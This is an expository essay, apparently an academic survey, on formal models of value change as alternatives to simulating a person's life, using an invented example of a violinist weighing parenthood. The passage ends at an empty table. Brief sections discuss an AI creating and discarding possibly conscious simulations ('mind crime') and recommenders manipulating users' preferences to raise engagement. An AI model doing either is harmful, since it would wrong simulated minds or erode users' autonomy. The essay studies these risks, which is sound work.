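# Formal Models of Value Change as Substitutes for Simulating Lived Experience

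## Why replace the simulation of a life with a model of how values change?

Formal models of value change use explicit variables and rules to describe how a person's values shift over time. They could be used to predict what a person would value after an experience, without the far more demanding step of simulating the person living through it on a computer. A faithful enough simulation might itself be a person, so running it might harm someone. A model with a handful of variables carries no such risk, but it may be wrong about what the person would value.

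Ruth, an invented example, is an orchestral violinist in her thirties who is deciding whether to have a first child. Her job matters a great deal to her, but she expects parenthood to change what she values, because she has watched this happen to friends who were just as serious about their work. She does not know whether to plan around her current values or the ones she would have as a parent.

### Preferences, utilities and changes of value

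A preference is a person's ranking of one alternative above another at a particular time. Ruth would most like to have a child and keep her post. Her second choice is to keep the post without having a child, and her last is to have a child and lose the post. A utility function gives each outcome a number that represents how strongly she values it. One standard way to find these numbers uses gambles. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) traces this method to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Ruth's best outcome is set at 10 and her worst at 0. The number for the middle outcome depends on which gamble between those two she finds as good as getting the middle outcome for certain. If that gamble has a 60% chance of the best outcome, the middle one gets a 6.

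Decision theorists then work out the expected utility of each option, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that Ruth's post is safe if she has no child, and that she gives herself an even chance of keeping it if she has one. Having a child has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than the 6 for staying childless, so she should stay childless. Now she learns that nine in ten of the players who took parental leave came back to their posts. The expected utility of having a child rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so she should have the child. Her preference between the two options has reversed because her beliefs changed, although she cares about the same things as before.

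Value change is different. It is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake, as opposed to a change in beliefs about how to get it. Imagine Ruth two years after the birth. Her beliefs about the orchestra are the same, but she now ranks having this child and no post far above having the post and no child. In the arithmetic, new facts alter the probabilities and value change alters the utilities. (Whether a 6 on the earlier scale means the same as a 6 on the later one is a hard question, but a reversed ranking is visible without settling it.)

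In a real life the two kinds of change tend to happen together, and the philosopher L. A. Paul built her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* on cases where they do. On her definition, as Randell sets it out, an experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches someone what a new kind of experience is like and they could not have learned this beforehand. The usual example is tasting a durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative when it significantly changes something at the core of who a person is, such as their values, their political convictions or how they see the people they love. Divorce and therapy can both do this. A transformative experience is transformative in both ways. Paul's examples, as Arvan reports them in *Transformative Experiences*, are having a first child, gaining a new sense such as hearing, and becoming a vampire. An experience can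 also be only one of these. Tasting a durian leaves most people's values unchanged, and a second divorce might change someone again without teaching them what divorce is like.

People can imagine some new experiences by drawing on familiar ones. An article from the John Templeton Foundation, a research funder, gives the example of an avocado milkshake. Anyone who has had avocados and milkshakes can guess what it tastes like. Paul thinks parenthood has no such familiar ingredients, and that neither nannying nor holding a friend's baby supplies them. If she is right, imagining parenthood cannot show Ruth what she would come to value. Paul also makes the more contested claim that ordinary decision theory cannot guide a choice like this one.

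### Why anyone would want a person's later values

Ruth wants to know what she would value because she will have to live with the result. Other people may also want to know, because they have to act on her behalf and what she asks for today may be a poor guide. The best-known proposal for acting on what people would value comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, and it concerns what a very powerful AI should do for humanity as a whole.

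Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose if he knew the facts his volition, and calls working it out extrapolation. Extrapolation is trivial in this case because it corrects a belief and leaves Fred's wants unchanged. In a second case, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His real motive is hatred of Steve, but he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and with less hatred he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Here extrapolation changes what Fred cares about, and his own hope to hate nobody justifies the change.

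Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this to everyone. The AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together, and it would act only where the results agree. Yudkowsky wants to look past present values because they may contain errors that nobody has noticed. He points to racial segregation on American buses, which was within living memory when he wrote, and supposes that some practice that seems harmless today will look as bad to a later generation, in which case it would be better to find out in advance.

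He also grades extrapolations by distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the result. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible. Paul's cases fit awkwardly on this scale. Ruth can understand the sentence "you will care more about the child than about the orchestra", but if Paul is right, she lacks acquaintance with the thing that would make it true, and further argument will not provide that.

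A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, idealises a person in three ways: they know more, have considered more arguments, and understand and control themselves better. The list does not include lived experience, but complete knowledge may require it. If complete knowledge includes knowing what it is like to be a parent, and only parenthood teaches that, then a fully informed Ruth has in some sense been a parent. The same page describes CEV as far too hard a target for a first attempt at advanced AI, and Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that he might scrap it within a year. The proposal still shows why someone might need values that a person does not yet have.

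Yudkowsky's idea was to extrapolate people's values using a detailed model of each individual mind. The model would approximate the ideal of adding new knowledge to the mind, letting it think for a year, and seeing what its opinions are after fifty years of growing up. For Ruth, that means a person simulation, which is a computation that reproduces her mental processes as she lives through the birth, the broken nights and the first years of school. Someone then asks the simulated Ruth what she cares about. Nobody has to imagine how her values would change, because the simulation reproduces the process that would change them.

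### The fidelity-personhood dilemma

The trouble with that method fits into a short argument.

1. Some changes of value come about only through living an experience, by way of mental processes that unfold during it.
2. A simulation can reveal such a change only if it reproduces those processes in sufficient detail.
3. A computation that reproduces a person's mental processes in that much detail may itself be a person.
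4. A simulated person can suffer during the run, and may die when the run ends.
5. A simulation too coarse to be a person may leave out the very processes that produce the change.
6. So anyone who uses simulation to learn such values risks either harming a person or getting the values wrong.

Premise 3 draws most on a later essay, Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates*, which compares the modelling of people with the history of astronomy. Early astronomers described the planets with cycles and epicycles that bore little resemblance to the real solar system. Later astronomers tracked a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, accurately enough to deduce Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Their models were accurate because they resembled the planets point by point. An AI trying to predict people equally accurately, including why they talk about having subjective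 experience, might arrive at a model detailed enough to be a person. Such a model would say it was conscious if asked, for much the same reason that the original person does. Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists this as the problem of sapient models.

The premise assumes that a system need not be made of biological tissue to have a mind, provided it implements the right computational structures and processes. Nick Bostrom, in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, describes this assumption as common in the philosophy of mind, though some philosophers reject it. Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, that nobody, including the experts, knows whether AI systems are or soon will be conscious. He is writing about AI generally, but the same uncertainty applies to copies of particular people. The argument holds even if the simulation only might be a person, because a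 serious chance of creating someone and then switching her off is a reason to hesitate.

The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* quotes a principle from Carl Shulman and Bostrom's paper that supports premise 4: two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the mistreatment of conscious simulations "mind crime". A page on the forum LessWrong gives the typical case, in which an AI trying to predict human behaviour creates simulations so detailed that they are conscious, tests scenarios on them, and discards them. This harms the simulated minds even if nothing outside the computer changes.

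In Ruth's case the number of possible victims grows quickly. A simulated mother needs a simulated child who responds to her richly enough to change her as a real child would, and probably a partner as well. Yudkowsky made the general point in 2004 that the extrapolation should cover people's dealings with one another, not the person someone would become alone in a padded cell. A single run would not be enough, because Ruth's later values could depend on chance, such as whether her baby was easy or difficult, and Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to report this "spread" rather than a single answer. The direct way to measure spread is to run the life many times, and each run could contain a family.

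The weakest steps are 2 and 5. A change that comes about only through experience may still be predictable without reproducing the experience. A life insurer predicts how many of its customers will die next year without modelling their hearts. Yudkowsky answers the worry similarly in the 2004 essay, noting that he can imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new people. He accepts that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately anyone could predict an individual. He is more hopeful about predicting humanity as a whole, since an approximate method might give 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition after extrapolation.

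That reply helps CEV more than it helps Ruth, because she wants to know about herself, and he expects predictions about individuals to be less accurate. He also worries that a ban on sentient simulations might introduce systematic bias. If the features that make a simulation a person are also the ones through which parenthood changes people, then a coarse simulation would be both noisy and biased toward predicting that Ruth stays as she is.

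### Explicit models, and what they would have to do

The proposed way out of the dilemma is an explicit model, a stated set of variables and rules for calculating a person's later values without reproducing their mental life. Epicycles similarly gave astronomers usable predictions without resembling the solar system. A very simple model of Ruth might have one number for how much she cares about playing, another for how much she cares about a child, and a rule for how each changes after a birth. Anyone could work through it on paper, and nobody would suffer during the calculation.

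Such models already exist, though their builders mostly had other purposes. The theorists Franz Dietrich and Christian List treat a change of preference as a change in the reasons that motivate a person. Computer scientists use records of behaviour to estimate how a recommender system changes what its users want. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose position Randell summarises, would have Ruth list the utilities she might come to have, assign each a probability based on statistics and other parents' testimony, and then take a weighted sum of her past, present and possible future utilities.

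All of these models have a drawback that simulation avoids. A simulation of Ruth would produce the change by itself, even if nobody understood why it happened. The builder of an explicit model has to write the rule for the change or learn it from data about other people or Ruth's own past. The model can therefore contain only changes that somebody thought to represent or that show up in the data. Adding more of Ruth's psychology should improve the model, but it's unclear at what point it would become a simulation of her.

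Whether to replace a simulation with a model of value change depends on the task, and the model might have three tasks. Prediction is working out what values the experience would produce. Selection is deciding whether the earlier or the later values should guide the decision. Warrant is judging whether to accept the change. A model that succeeds at one task may fail at another.

Randell's example of a new teacher shows that they are separate. Someone goes into teaching out of concern for pupils and joins jaded colleagues. A model might correctly predict that in ten years she will value her colleagues' approval above teaching well. That would not settle whether she should choose her career now by her present values or her future ones. Nor would it make the change a good one, and most people would call it a corruption even if the older teacher was content. Conversely, Ruth could adopt a rule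 for selection, such as giving her present and future selves equal weight, and still have no idea what her future self wants. She could also be certain that coming to love a child is a change to welcome without knowing whether it would happen to her.

The same gap appears for whole societies. Arbital's page on CEV considers asking an AI what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, and rejects the idea partly because "not every change is an improvement", since people might have damaged their own minds by then. The page calls for a criterion for which changes count as growth, such as those that come from learning facts or hearing more arguments. A perfect simulation would not supply one. Simulating five years of Ruth's life might reveal her later values and her sincere approval of them, but those same five years would have produced the approval.

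## Can a change of values be modelled as a change in which reasons count?

Ruth may already know most of the facts about orchestras and families. She knows that tours keep players away from home for weeks and that small children wake at night. Perhaps having a child would teach her little more, but would change which of these facts move her. Dietrich and List built a series of models on this idea, in which the reasons that count change but their ranking against one another stays the same.

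### One ranking behind many preferences

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, begin with a set of alternatives, which can be outcomes, policies or anything else a person might rank. Each alternative has some properties and lacks others. A dinner, for example, may or may not be vegetarian or fat-free. At any given time, only some of these properties shape the person's preferences. Dietrich and List call them motivationally salient, and the set of them is the person's motivational state, M. The model also has a weighing relation, which is a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, written with a sign like ≥.

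Let M(x) stand for the properties in M that alternative x has, and let x ≿ y mean that the person likes x at least as much as y. The model then comes down to one condition:

x ≿ y in state M if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

The person strictly prefers x to y exactly when x's combination of salient properties ranks above y's. Properties that are not salient do not affect the comparison.

Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes, one for each way of being sweet or not and healthy or not. Their weighing relation is

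{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > ∅,

where ∅ is the empty combination. There are four possible motivational states, and each yields a different order. In the table, ≻ marks a strict preference, ∼ marks indifference, and a plain cake is one that is not sweet.

| Salient properties | Order of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweet and healthy | sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy |
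| Sweet only | sweet healthy ∼ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain healthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
| Healthy only | sweet healthy ∼ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
| Neither | sweet healthy ∼ plain healthy ∼ sweet unhealthy ∼ plain unhealthy |

A person is choosing between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a plain, healthy one. When sweetness and healthiness are both salient, the comparison is {sweet} against {healthy}, and the person prefers the healthy cake. When only sweetness is salient, the plain cake has nothing in its favour, so the comparison is {sweet} against ∅ and the person prefers the sweet cake. The preference has reversed although the weighing relation is the same, and the person need not have learnt anything new about either cake.

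An experience can cause a switch like this. Someone who used to care whether food tastes rich may lose interest in that after suffering from gallstones, and choose food by whether it is healthy. In the model, "healthy" enters M and "rich" leaves it.

The modeller also has to decide which states are psychologically possible. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the money can lose sight of the good they do. A modeller who believed this would leave out any state in which both the money and the good done are salient.

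### What the theorem establishes

Dietrich and List derive the existence of a weighing relation from two axioms about how preferences in different states are related.

Under Axiom 1, only salient properties motivate, so a person is indifferent between two alternatives that have the same salient properties. Formally, if M(x) = M(y), then x ∼ y in state M.

Axiom 2 says that if more properties become salient but neither alternative has any of the new ones, the preference between the two stays the same. In symbols, if M is part of a larger state M′, and neither x nor y has any property that is in M′ but not in M, then x ≿ y in M if and only if x ≿ y in M′. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) gives the example of a diner who starts to care whether there is Bordeaux with the meal. This should not affect how the diner ranks two dinners without wine.

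Theorem 1 also assumes that whenever states M₁ and M₂ are possible, their overlap, M₁ ∩ M₂, is possible too. Under this closure condition, a person's preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them in every state.

The proof has to show that the ranking of two combinations of properties, A and B, is the same in every state where both can be compared. Suppose that in one state x has exactly the salient properties A and y has exactly B, and that in another state the same is true of x′ and y′. Closure guarantees that the overlap of the two states is also a possible state. By Axiom 2, each preference is the same in the overlap as in its original state, because neither alternative had any of the properties that were removed. In the overlap, x and x′ have the same salient properties, so by Axiom 1 the person is indifferent between them, and likewise between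 y and y′. The person must therefore rank x against y in the first state just as they rank x′ against y′ in the second.

Without closure the result can fail. Dietrich and List give a counterexample with abstract properties, which can be restated with jobs. Job a has good pay and a short commute, job b has good pay and prestige, and job c has none of these. Pay can be salient along with the commute, along with prestige or along with both, but never alone. When pay and the commute are salient, the job-hunter prefers b to c, so {pay} outranks ∅. When pay and prestige are salient, she prefers c to a, so ∅ outranks {pay}. If she is also indifferent between a and c in the first state, between b and c in the second, and among all three jobs when everything is salient, she satisfies both axioms, but no single ranking of sets of properties fits her preferences in every state.

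The theorem applies to anyone who satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't show that real people do. It also doesn't imply that Ruth has a ranking in her mind. Dietrich and List allow the weighing relation to be read either as only a summary of what she is disposed to prefer in various states or, more richly, as a record of her judgements about which combinations are better.

The gaps in the ranking matter more for prediction. The theorem determines the ranking only for combinations that some possible state brings into comparison, and an observer can learn it only from states the person has actually been in. If having a child of her own has never been salient for Ruth, her past preferences are no evidence of where it ranks.

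An observer also cannot always fill the gap by inference. The 2013 paper describes a buyer choosing among three cars, each with exactly two of three features (fast, big and environmentally friendly). In every state the buyer's preferences are transitive, meaning that if one car beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third. But in the weighing relation behind those preferences, fast outranks big, big outranks environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly outranks fast. This circle can arise because no car has just one of the features. Dietrich and List prove that a transitive ranking is available if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an alternative with exactly those reasons, but lives do not cover every combination.

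### Values as dimensions

Salary and time at home are matters of degree. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, therefore treat an alternative as a point in a space, x = (x₁, …, xₖ), with one coordinate for each dimension on which alternatives can differ. S is the set of salient dimensions. Under two axioms similar to the ones above, and provided that preferences are continuous and at least three dimensions are capable of affecting them, the person ranks alternatives by the total

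uₛ(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the dimensions j in S.

The value function vⱼ converts a position on dimension j into a number. The value functions stay fixed, and only the list of dimensions in the sum changes.

Suppose Ruth can keep her touring post or take a local one. For the touring post, her value functions give 9 for the music, 5 for the money and 2 for time with a child. For the local post, they give 4, 6 and 8. While only music and money are salient, the touring post scores higher, by 14 to 10. Once time with a child also becomes salient, the local post scores higher, by 18 to 16. Ruth values the music as much as before, but time with a child now outweighs it.

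Dietrich and List have changes of this size in mind. They describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, a workaholic whose priorities change after an illness, and a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour of another race.

However, because the dimensions are added together, each contributes the same amount regardless of the others. A sum of this form cannot represent money mattering more to Ruth when there is a child to feed. The model with properties can, because its weighing relation ranks whole combinations and does not have to add up their parts.

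### Is the change only new information?

A traditional economist could accept all these stories and still deny that anyone's basic preferences changed, by describing outcomes more finely. "Staying in the orchestra" becomes a gamble over many detailed outcomes, which include how it would feel to be on tour with a child at home. After the birth Ruth knows how it feels, so she revises her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. This changes which post she prefers, but not her preferences over the detailed outcomes.

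Dietrich and List accept that some changes of preference can be modelled as Bayesian learning, but deny that all can. Someone who learns by Bayes's rule must already have given every relevant outcome a probability above zero, so she cannot have been unaware of any of them. She must also be consistent over time, with no reason to guard against her own later preferences. Dietrich and List's counterexample is a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar. He expects that, once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and reverse his preference against drinking, but he does not think he would be better informed there.

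Dietrich and List also point out that learning is hard to undo. Once evidence rules out a possibility, that possibility does not come back, so Bayesian learning is a poor model of someone who switches repeatedly between two preferences. Every week for years, a violinist might care only about the performance while on stage and only about her daughter on the train home. The economist can accommodate her by treating "music, on stage" and "music, on the train" as different outcomes, but then the list of outcomes becomes enormous, and she must have beliefs and preferences about every item on it. Dietrich and List find this psychologically implausible. In the 2011 paper, they add the case of a poor person who grows rich and stops caring about anything related to poverty, while still knowing everything he knew about it.

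These arguments show that not every change of preference is learning, but they don't settle how much of a particular change is learning. The gallstones patient may avoid rich food because she has learnt how much it hurts, or because its richness is no longer salient to her. One way to check would be to offer her two equally healthy dishes, one of them rich, with a guarantee that neither will cause her pain. She will take the rich one if she has only learnt something, but won't mind which she gets if richness is no longer salient. If Paul is right about parenthood, it involves both learning and a change in what is salient, and the argument about awareness applies to it most directly.

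Dietrich and List also describe what they find a more promising way to keep basic preferences stable. The weighing relation can itself count as a preference over alternatives as the person perceives them. On this reading, the patient always preferred the same perceived things, but she now perceives a plate of food differently. The formulas are identical on both readings, and Dietrich and List leave the choice between them to psychology. So the model alone cannot show whether Ruth's deepest values would change. It can still be useful for predicting her choices, because they would change either way.

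### Making the model testable

Dietrich and List answer that their model makes definite predictions once someone adds three hypotheses, even though it leaves so much open that it might seem able to fit any behaviour. The first hypothesis is about which motivational states are possible, the second is a function f from contexts to states, and the third is about the weighing relation. A context is anything observable about the person's situation, including their circumstances in life. Together, the three hypotheses imply what the person will prefer in every context.

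Even one of these can make the model refutable. If at most three properties are ever salient at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations to tell apart, so a person who sorted dinners into nine levels of liking would refute the hypothesis. If f gives the same state in every context, the model reduces to the standard one with fixed preferences, which is also testable.

For Ruth, the relevant contexts are life before a birth and life after it. Her present preferences are evidence about f(before), but she wanted to find out f(after), the set of reasons that will motivate her once she has a child, which someone has to supply as an input. Dietrich and List treat salience as a basic notion of the theory and explicitly leave it to psychology to discover which properties are salient when. Their 2011 paper calls the model "macroscopic" because it leaves open why a dimension gains or loses salience.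 That makes sense for a general theory of choice, but a substitute for a simulation would need to work out f(after) rather than take it as given.

### Which properties are salient?

Even the reasons that count for a person now are hard to identify. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. The coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property predicts the right choice, although colour is not a reason for it. Schwarz finds no informative account in Dietrich and List's work of what makes taste the salient property instead. They could define a salient property as one that is a reason for the person's preference, but then they could not explain reasons in terms of salience, and it would be unclear how attention is relevant.

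Prediction has the same problem. Suppose every post that Ruth has fought for offered both superb music and prestige. A model in which the music motivates her fits her record exactly as well as one in which the prestige does. If an obscure but excellent quartet makes her an offer after the birth, she will be tempted according to the first model but not the second.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is to vary the properties of the options separately. Suppose a woman doesn't care whether her coffee comes in a red cup or a blue one, but prefers coffee to tea when the cups match. Then taste affects her choice and cup colour doesn't. Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022) turn this test into a definition in *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*. A set of properties is relevant at a given time if the person strictly prefers one of two alternatives that differ in exactly those properties,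 and is indifferent between any two that differ in only some of them. The definition isn't circular because it refers to choices and a list of properties, not to reasons.

The definition works only where the right comparisons exist. If music and prestige always come together, Boissonnet and colleagues keep both and treat them as jointly relevant, which leaves undecided which of the two matters in the case of Ruth's quartet. The definition also relies on choices a person has already made, so it could reveal what moves Ruth as a mother only after she had made choices as one.

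Dietrich and List's 2011 paper provides the basis for another reply by offering two ways to read the axioms. On the first reading, the axioms help define salience. If someone is not indifferent between two alternatives that match on every supposedly salient dimension, the modeller has picked the wrong dimensions. This answers Schwarz, but it makes the axioms hard to refute, since the modeller can respond to any violation by changing the list of dimensions. On the second reading, salience is a psychological fact about how the person imagines or perceives the alternatives. The axioms could then be false, and testing them requires a way to measure salience that does not start from the preferences it is meant to explain.

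When a change in preference seems to violate an axiom, a modeller may be tempted to revise the list of properties that became salient. The 2013 paper considers a diner who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. The diner starts to care about Bordeaux, becomes more sophisticated about food in general, and now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves wine, so Axiom 2 seems to fail. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, sophisticated food, became salient at the same time. That is plausible for this diner, but a modeller who is always allowed to add a property afterwards will never have to admit a violation.

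### What could fill in the later state

A theory of salience might supply f(after) without a simulation. Dietrich and List sketch three candidates in the 2013 paper without choosing among them. A reason might move people as soon as they have the concept of it, only once they understand it qualitatively, or only while they are attending to it.

The second candidate is closest to Paul's view of transformative experience. Dietrich and List's example is a policy maker who knows that some policies lead to war but has no real sense of what war involves, and so gives it no weight. Parenthood might work similarly, with Ruth starting to give weight to reasons to do with the child once she knows what it is like to have one. This would give f some content, because the reasons that begin to count would be the ones the experience helps people understand.

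The model explains how people gain values better than how they lose them. The gallstones patient stopped caring about rich food, but she hadn't forgotten what butter tastes like. Much of what Ruth fears is the same kind of loss, in which she would understand the orchestra as well as ever but no longer be moved by it. The attention account can easily describe this, since a parent short of sleep may have little attention left for a Mahler score. But Ruth would still need to predict what will hold her attention in two years.

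Boissonnet and colleagues also propose a rule for how one state leads to the next. Each time people become aware of a property, they decide whether it should count from then on. They base these decisions on a meta-preference, a ranking of the preferences they might have. An employer who notices that she has been judging candidates by gender can decide to stop. The rule forbids certain reversals, so once she has stopped, she cannot start again unless her attitude to some other property has since changed.

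This comes nearer to what Ruth needs, but the model still takes as given the order in which people become aware of things, and that order can matter a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, two voters with identical preferences learn the same facts about a politician in different orders. The one who learns that he belongs to her side before she hears about his corruption may decide to ignore it, and the two can end up with opposite views. The rule also covers only deliberate changes. Ruth might endorse caring more about a child, but she expects that change to happen without her deciding on it.

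### Weights that stay fixed

Even if someone knew which reasons would be salient after the birth, the prediction would still depend on the fixed weighing relation, which can have a larger effect than one might expect. Dietrich and List show this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

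The weighing relation in their example ranks combinations by the total of the payoffs in them. For a self-interested player, only "I get this much" is salient, so defecting is always better (3 against 2 if the other player cooperates, 1 against 0 if the other defects). For a player who also finds the other's payoff salient, cooperating is always better (4 against 3, and 3 against 2). The weighing relation is the same for both players, even though a change from selfishness to concern for others is about as deep as changes of value go.

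The example works because even the selfish player's ranking already counted the other player's money as equal to their own, though this had no effect. Similarly, Ruth's weighing relation would already have to fix how much her child will count against a season of concerts. If she is already disposed to care that much, the model describes her correctly, but her present choices don't show how strong that disposition is. If years of looking after the child create the disposition, there is no fixed ranking to discover, and the model is wrong about her. Dietrich and List leave open whether deliberation can alter the weighing relation, and they do not model experiences that would alter it.

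Smaller changes are also a problem for the model. Suppose music and family time both matter to Ruth before and after the birth, and only their relative importance shifts. The same properties are salient in both periods, so the model assigns her the same preferences in both. A modeller could defend the model by claiming that a narrower property, "time with my own child", has become salient, as sophisticated food did for the diner.

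*Salient Preference Dynamics*, by Hyland, Kraus and Wooldridge, models such shifts by making salience a matter of degree, an extension Dietrich and List left for later work. Each feature j gets a share of attention sⱼ, the shares sum to 1, and the person ranks alternatives by Σ sⱼvⱼ(xⱼ). In their example, a student is choosing between computer science and medicine. For salary, computer science is worth 50 to the student and medicine 80. For difficulty, computer science is worth 20 and medicine, which is harder, 10. With attention split equally, medicine wins by 45 to 35. If difficulty takes up 80% of the student's attention, computer science wins by 26 to 24.

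In this model, Ruth's music and family time could swap in importance without either one ceasing to count. But the values vⱼ remain fixed. Modelling a student who came to enjoy hard courses would require a different value function for difficulty, which a shift of attention can't provide. Hyland and colleagues also take the shares of attention as given, so their model requires a number for each reason that will count for Ruth after the birth, while Dietrich and List's requires only a list of those reasons.

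## Can preference shifts be learned from records of what people choose?

Every model in the last section needs someone to specify in advance which reasons will move Ruth after a birth, or how she will divide her attention between them. The alternative is to collect records of many people's choices over time and have a computer learn from them how preferences change. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or articles each user sees, produce such records in large numbers. They may also influence the people in those records, because repeatedly seeing one kind of video can change what someone likes. A preference change that a system causes in this way is called an induced preference shift.

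Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a method for predicting how recommenders shift users' preferences. As far as they knew, all earlier researchers on the subject had assumed a rule for how preferences change, and they wanted to learn the rule from data instead. They also wanted to predict shifts before a new recommender goes live, because a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to make its users easier to please.

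### From choices to hidden preferences

The method represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, one for each feature that content can have. Each item x has a list of the same length, and its value to the user is uₜ · x, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. So uₜ works as a utility function over items. If Ruth's list is 0.8 for music and 0.6 for family life, a concert film with the list (1, 0) is worth 0.8 to her, and a documentary about families with the list (0, 1) is worth 0.6. All the numbers in uₜ can change over time, unlike Dietrich and List's weighing relation.

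Nobody can observe uₜ. A platform knows only which items it offered, called the slate, and which one the user picked. To get from choices back to preferences, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model, the conditional logit:

P(x | s, u) ∝ exp(β u · x), for each item x in the slate s.

The number β sets how reliably the user picks what she likes best. If β is 1, Ruth picks the concert film over the documentary about 55% of the time. If β is 4, she picks it about 69% of the time, although she likes the two films as much as before.

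A neural network then reads a user's past slates and choices and produces a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice model turns this into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate:

P(xₜ₊₁ | history, sₜ₊₁) = Σ P(xₜ₊₁ | u, sₜ₊₁) P(u | history), summed over the possible preferences u.

Training compares the network's prediction with the user's actual choice and adjusts the network. The data don't include the user's true preferences, so the network improves by better estimating the preferences behind her choices, including how they have changed since the last slate of options.

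To predict what would happen under a recommender that nobody has used yet, Carroll and colleagues run the trained network forward:

1. The network reads a user's real history and estimates her next preferences.
2. The new recommender picks a slate.
3. The program draws a choice from the predicted probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the invented choice to the history, as if they had really occurred, and starts again from step 1.

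Each run gives one possible future, and averaging over many runs gives a distribution of preferences at each later date. The same network design can also estimate a user's preferences when she joined from her later choices, then predict how they would have developed with a different recommender from the start.

### Two baselines for a safe shift

Someone still has to judge whether a predicted shift is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues do this without trying to define good shifts. They name a few shifts that they trust not to go badly wrong, call these "safe shifts", and flag any recommender that takes users far from them.

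"Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" compares the preference shifts a recommender causes with two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, u₀. The paper calls this baseline very crude, since people change their minds all the time for ordinary reasons and a system that kept everybody the same would be a bad one. The second is natural preference shifts, the way preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. The ideal baseline, according to the paper, would be the preferences of someone who could see all the content and had full control over how her tastes developed. No such users exist, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's own aims.

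The distance between a policy's shift and a safe one compares how two sets of preferences value the same choices:

D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ], summed over time.

Here xₜ is what the user picks under the policy, uₜ is what she has come to prefer, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is what she would have preferred under the baseline. If Ruth now picks clips that she values at 0.9 but would have valued at 0.2 under her initial preferences, each pick adds 0.7 to the distance. Carroll and colleagues also train recommenders with a penalty for distance, which amounts to maximising the sum of engagement as valued by the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Giving the three equal weight is a choice about how much her earlier and hypothetical preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* builds a general formal language for such problems, in which the same event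 can have a different value under each set of preferences a person might hold.

### The test

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe real users' true preferences. They represented each user's preferences and each item's features as directions on a circle, and an item's value to a user depended on the angle between the two. Users' preferences started near 130°. Users chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80°, and most consistently near 270°. Consistent users generate more engagement, so the recommender had an incentive to shift preferences towards 270°.

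Carroll and colleagues trained the network on 7,500 simulated trajectories of ten steps each and checked it on another 2,500. For comparison, they calculated the best possible estimates using full knowledge of the rule for how the users changed. The network did about as well without being given that rule. It also predicted how a population would drift under a purely random recommender, although none of its training data came from that recommender.

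That was an easy test of generalisation, though. In half the trajectories, the recommender showed an even mix of content four times out of five, which is close to random, and in the other half it picked narrow bands of content at random. Real platforms mostly show people content they expect users to like, so their logs contain much less information about how people respond to anything else.

In the next experiment, a recommender policy trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.28 for one trained with the penalty. But it drove users towards a single region of the circle, and its content was worth −0.08 to them by their initial preferences. The sum of all three scores was 6.33 for this policy, 16.05 for the penalised policy, and 9.69 for a short-sighted policy that maximised only the next step's engagement. The penalised policy's high sum shows that the training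 worked, since it was trained to maximise that sum, but not that the sum measures anything users would care about.

A real company could not look up its users' true preferences and might not want to test a manipulative policy on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained policies entirely inside the learned model and used that model to score them. Each cell in the table gives the true score followed by the model's estimate.

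| Policy | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
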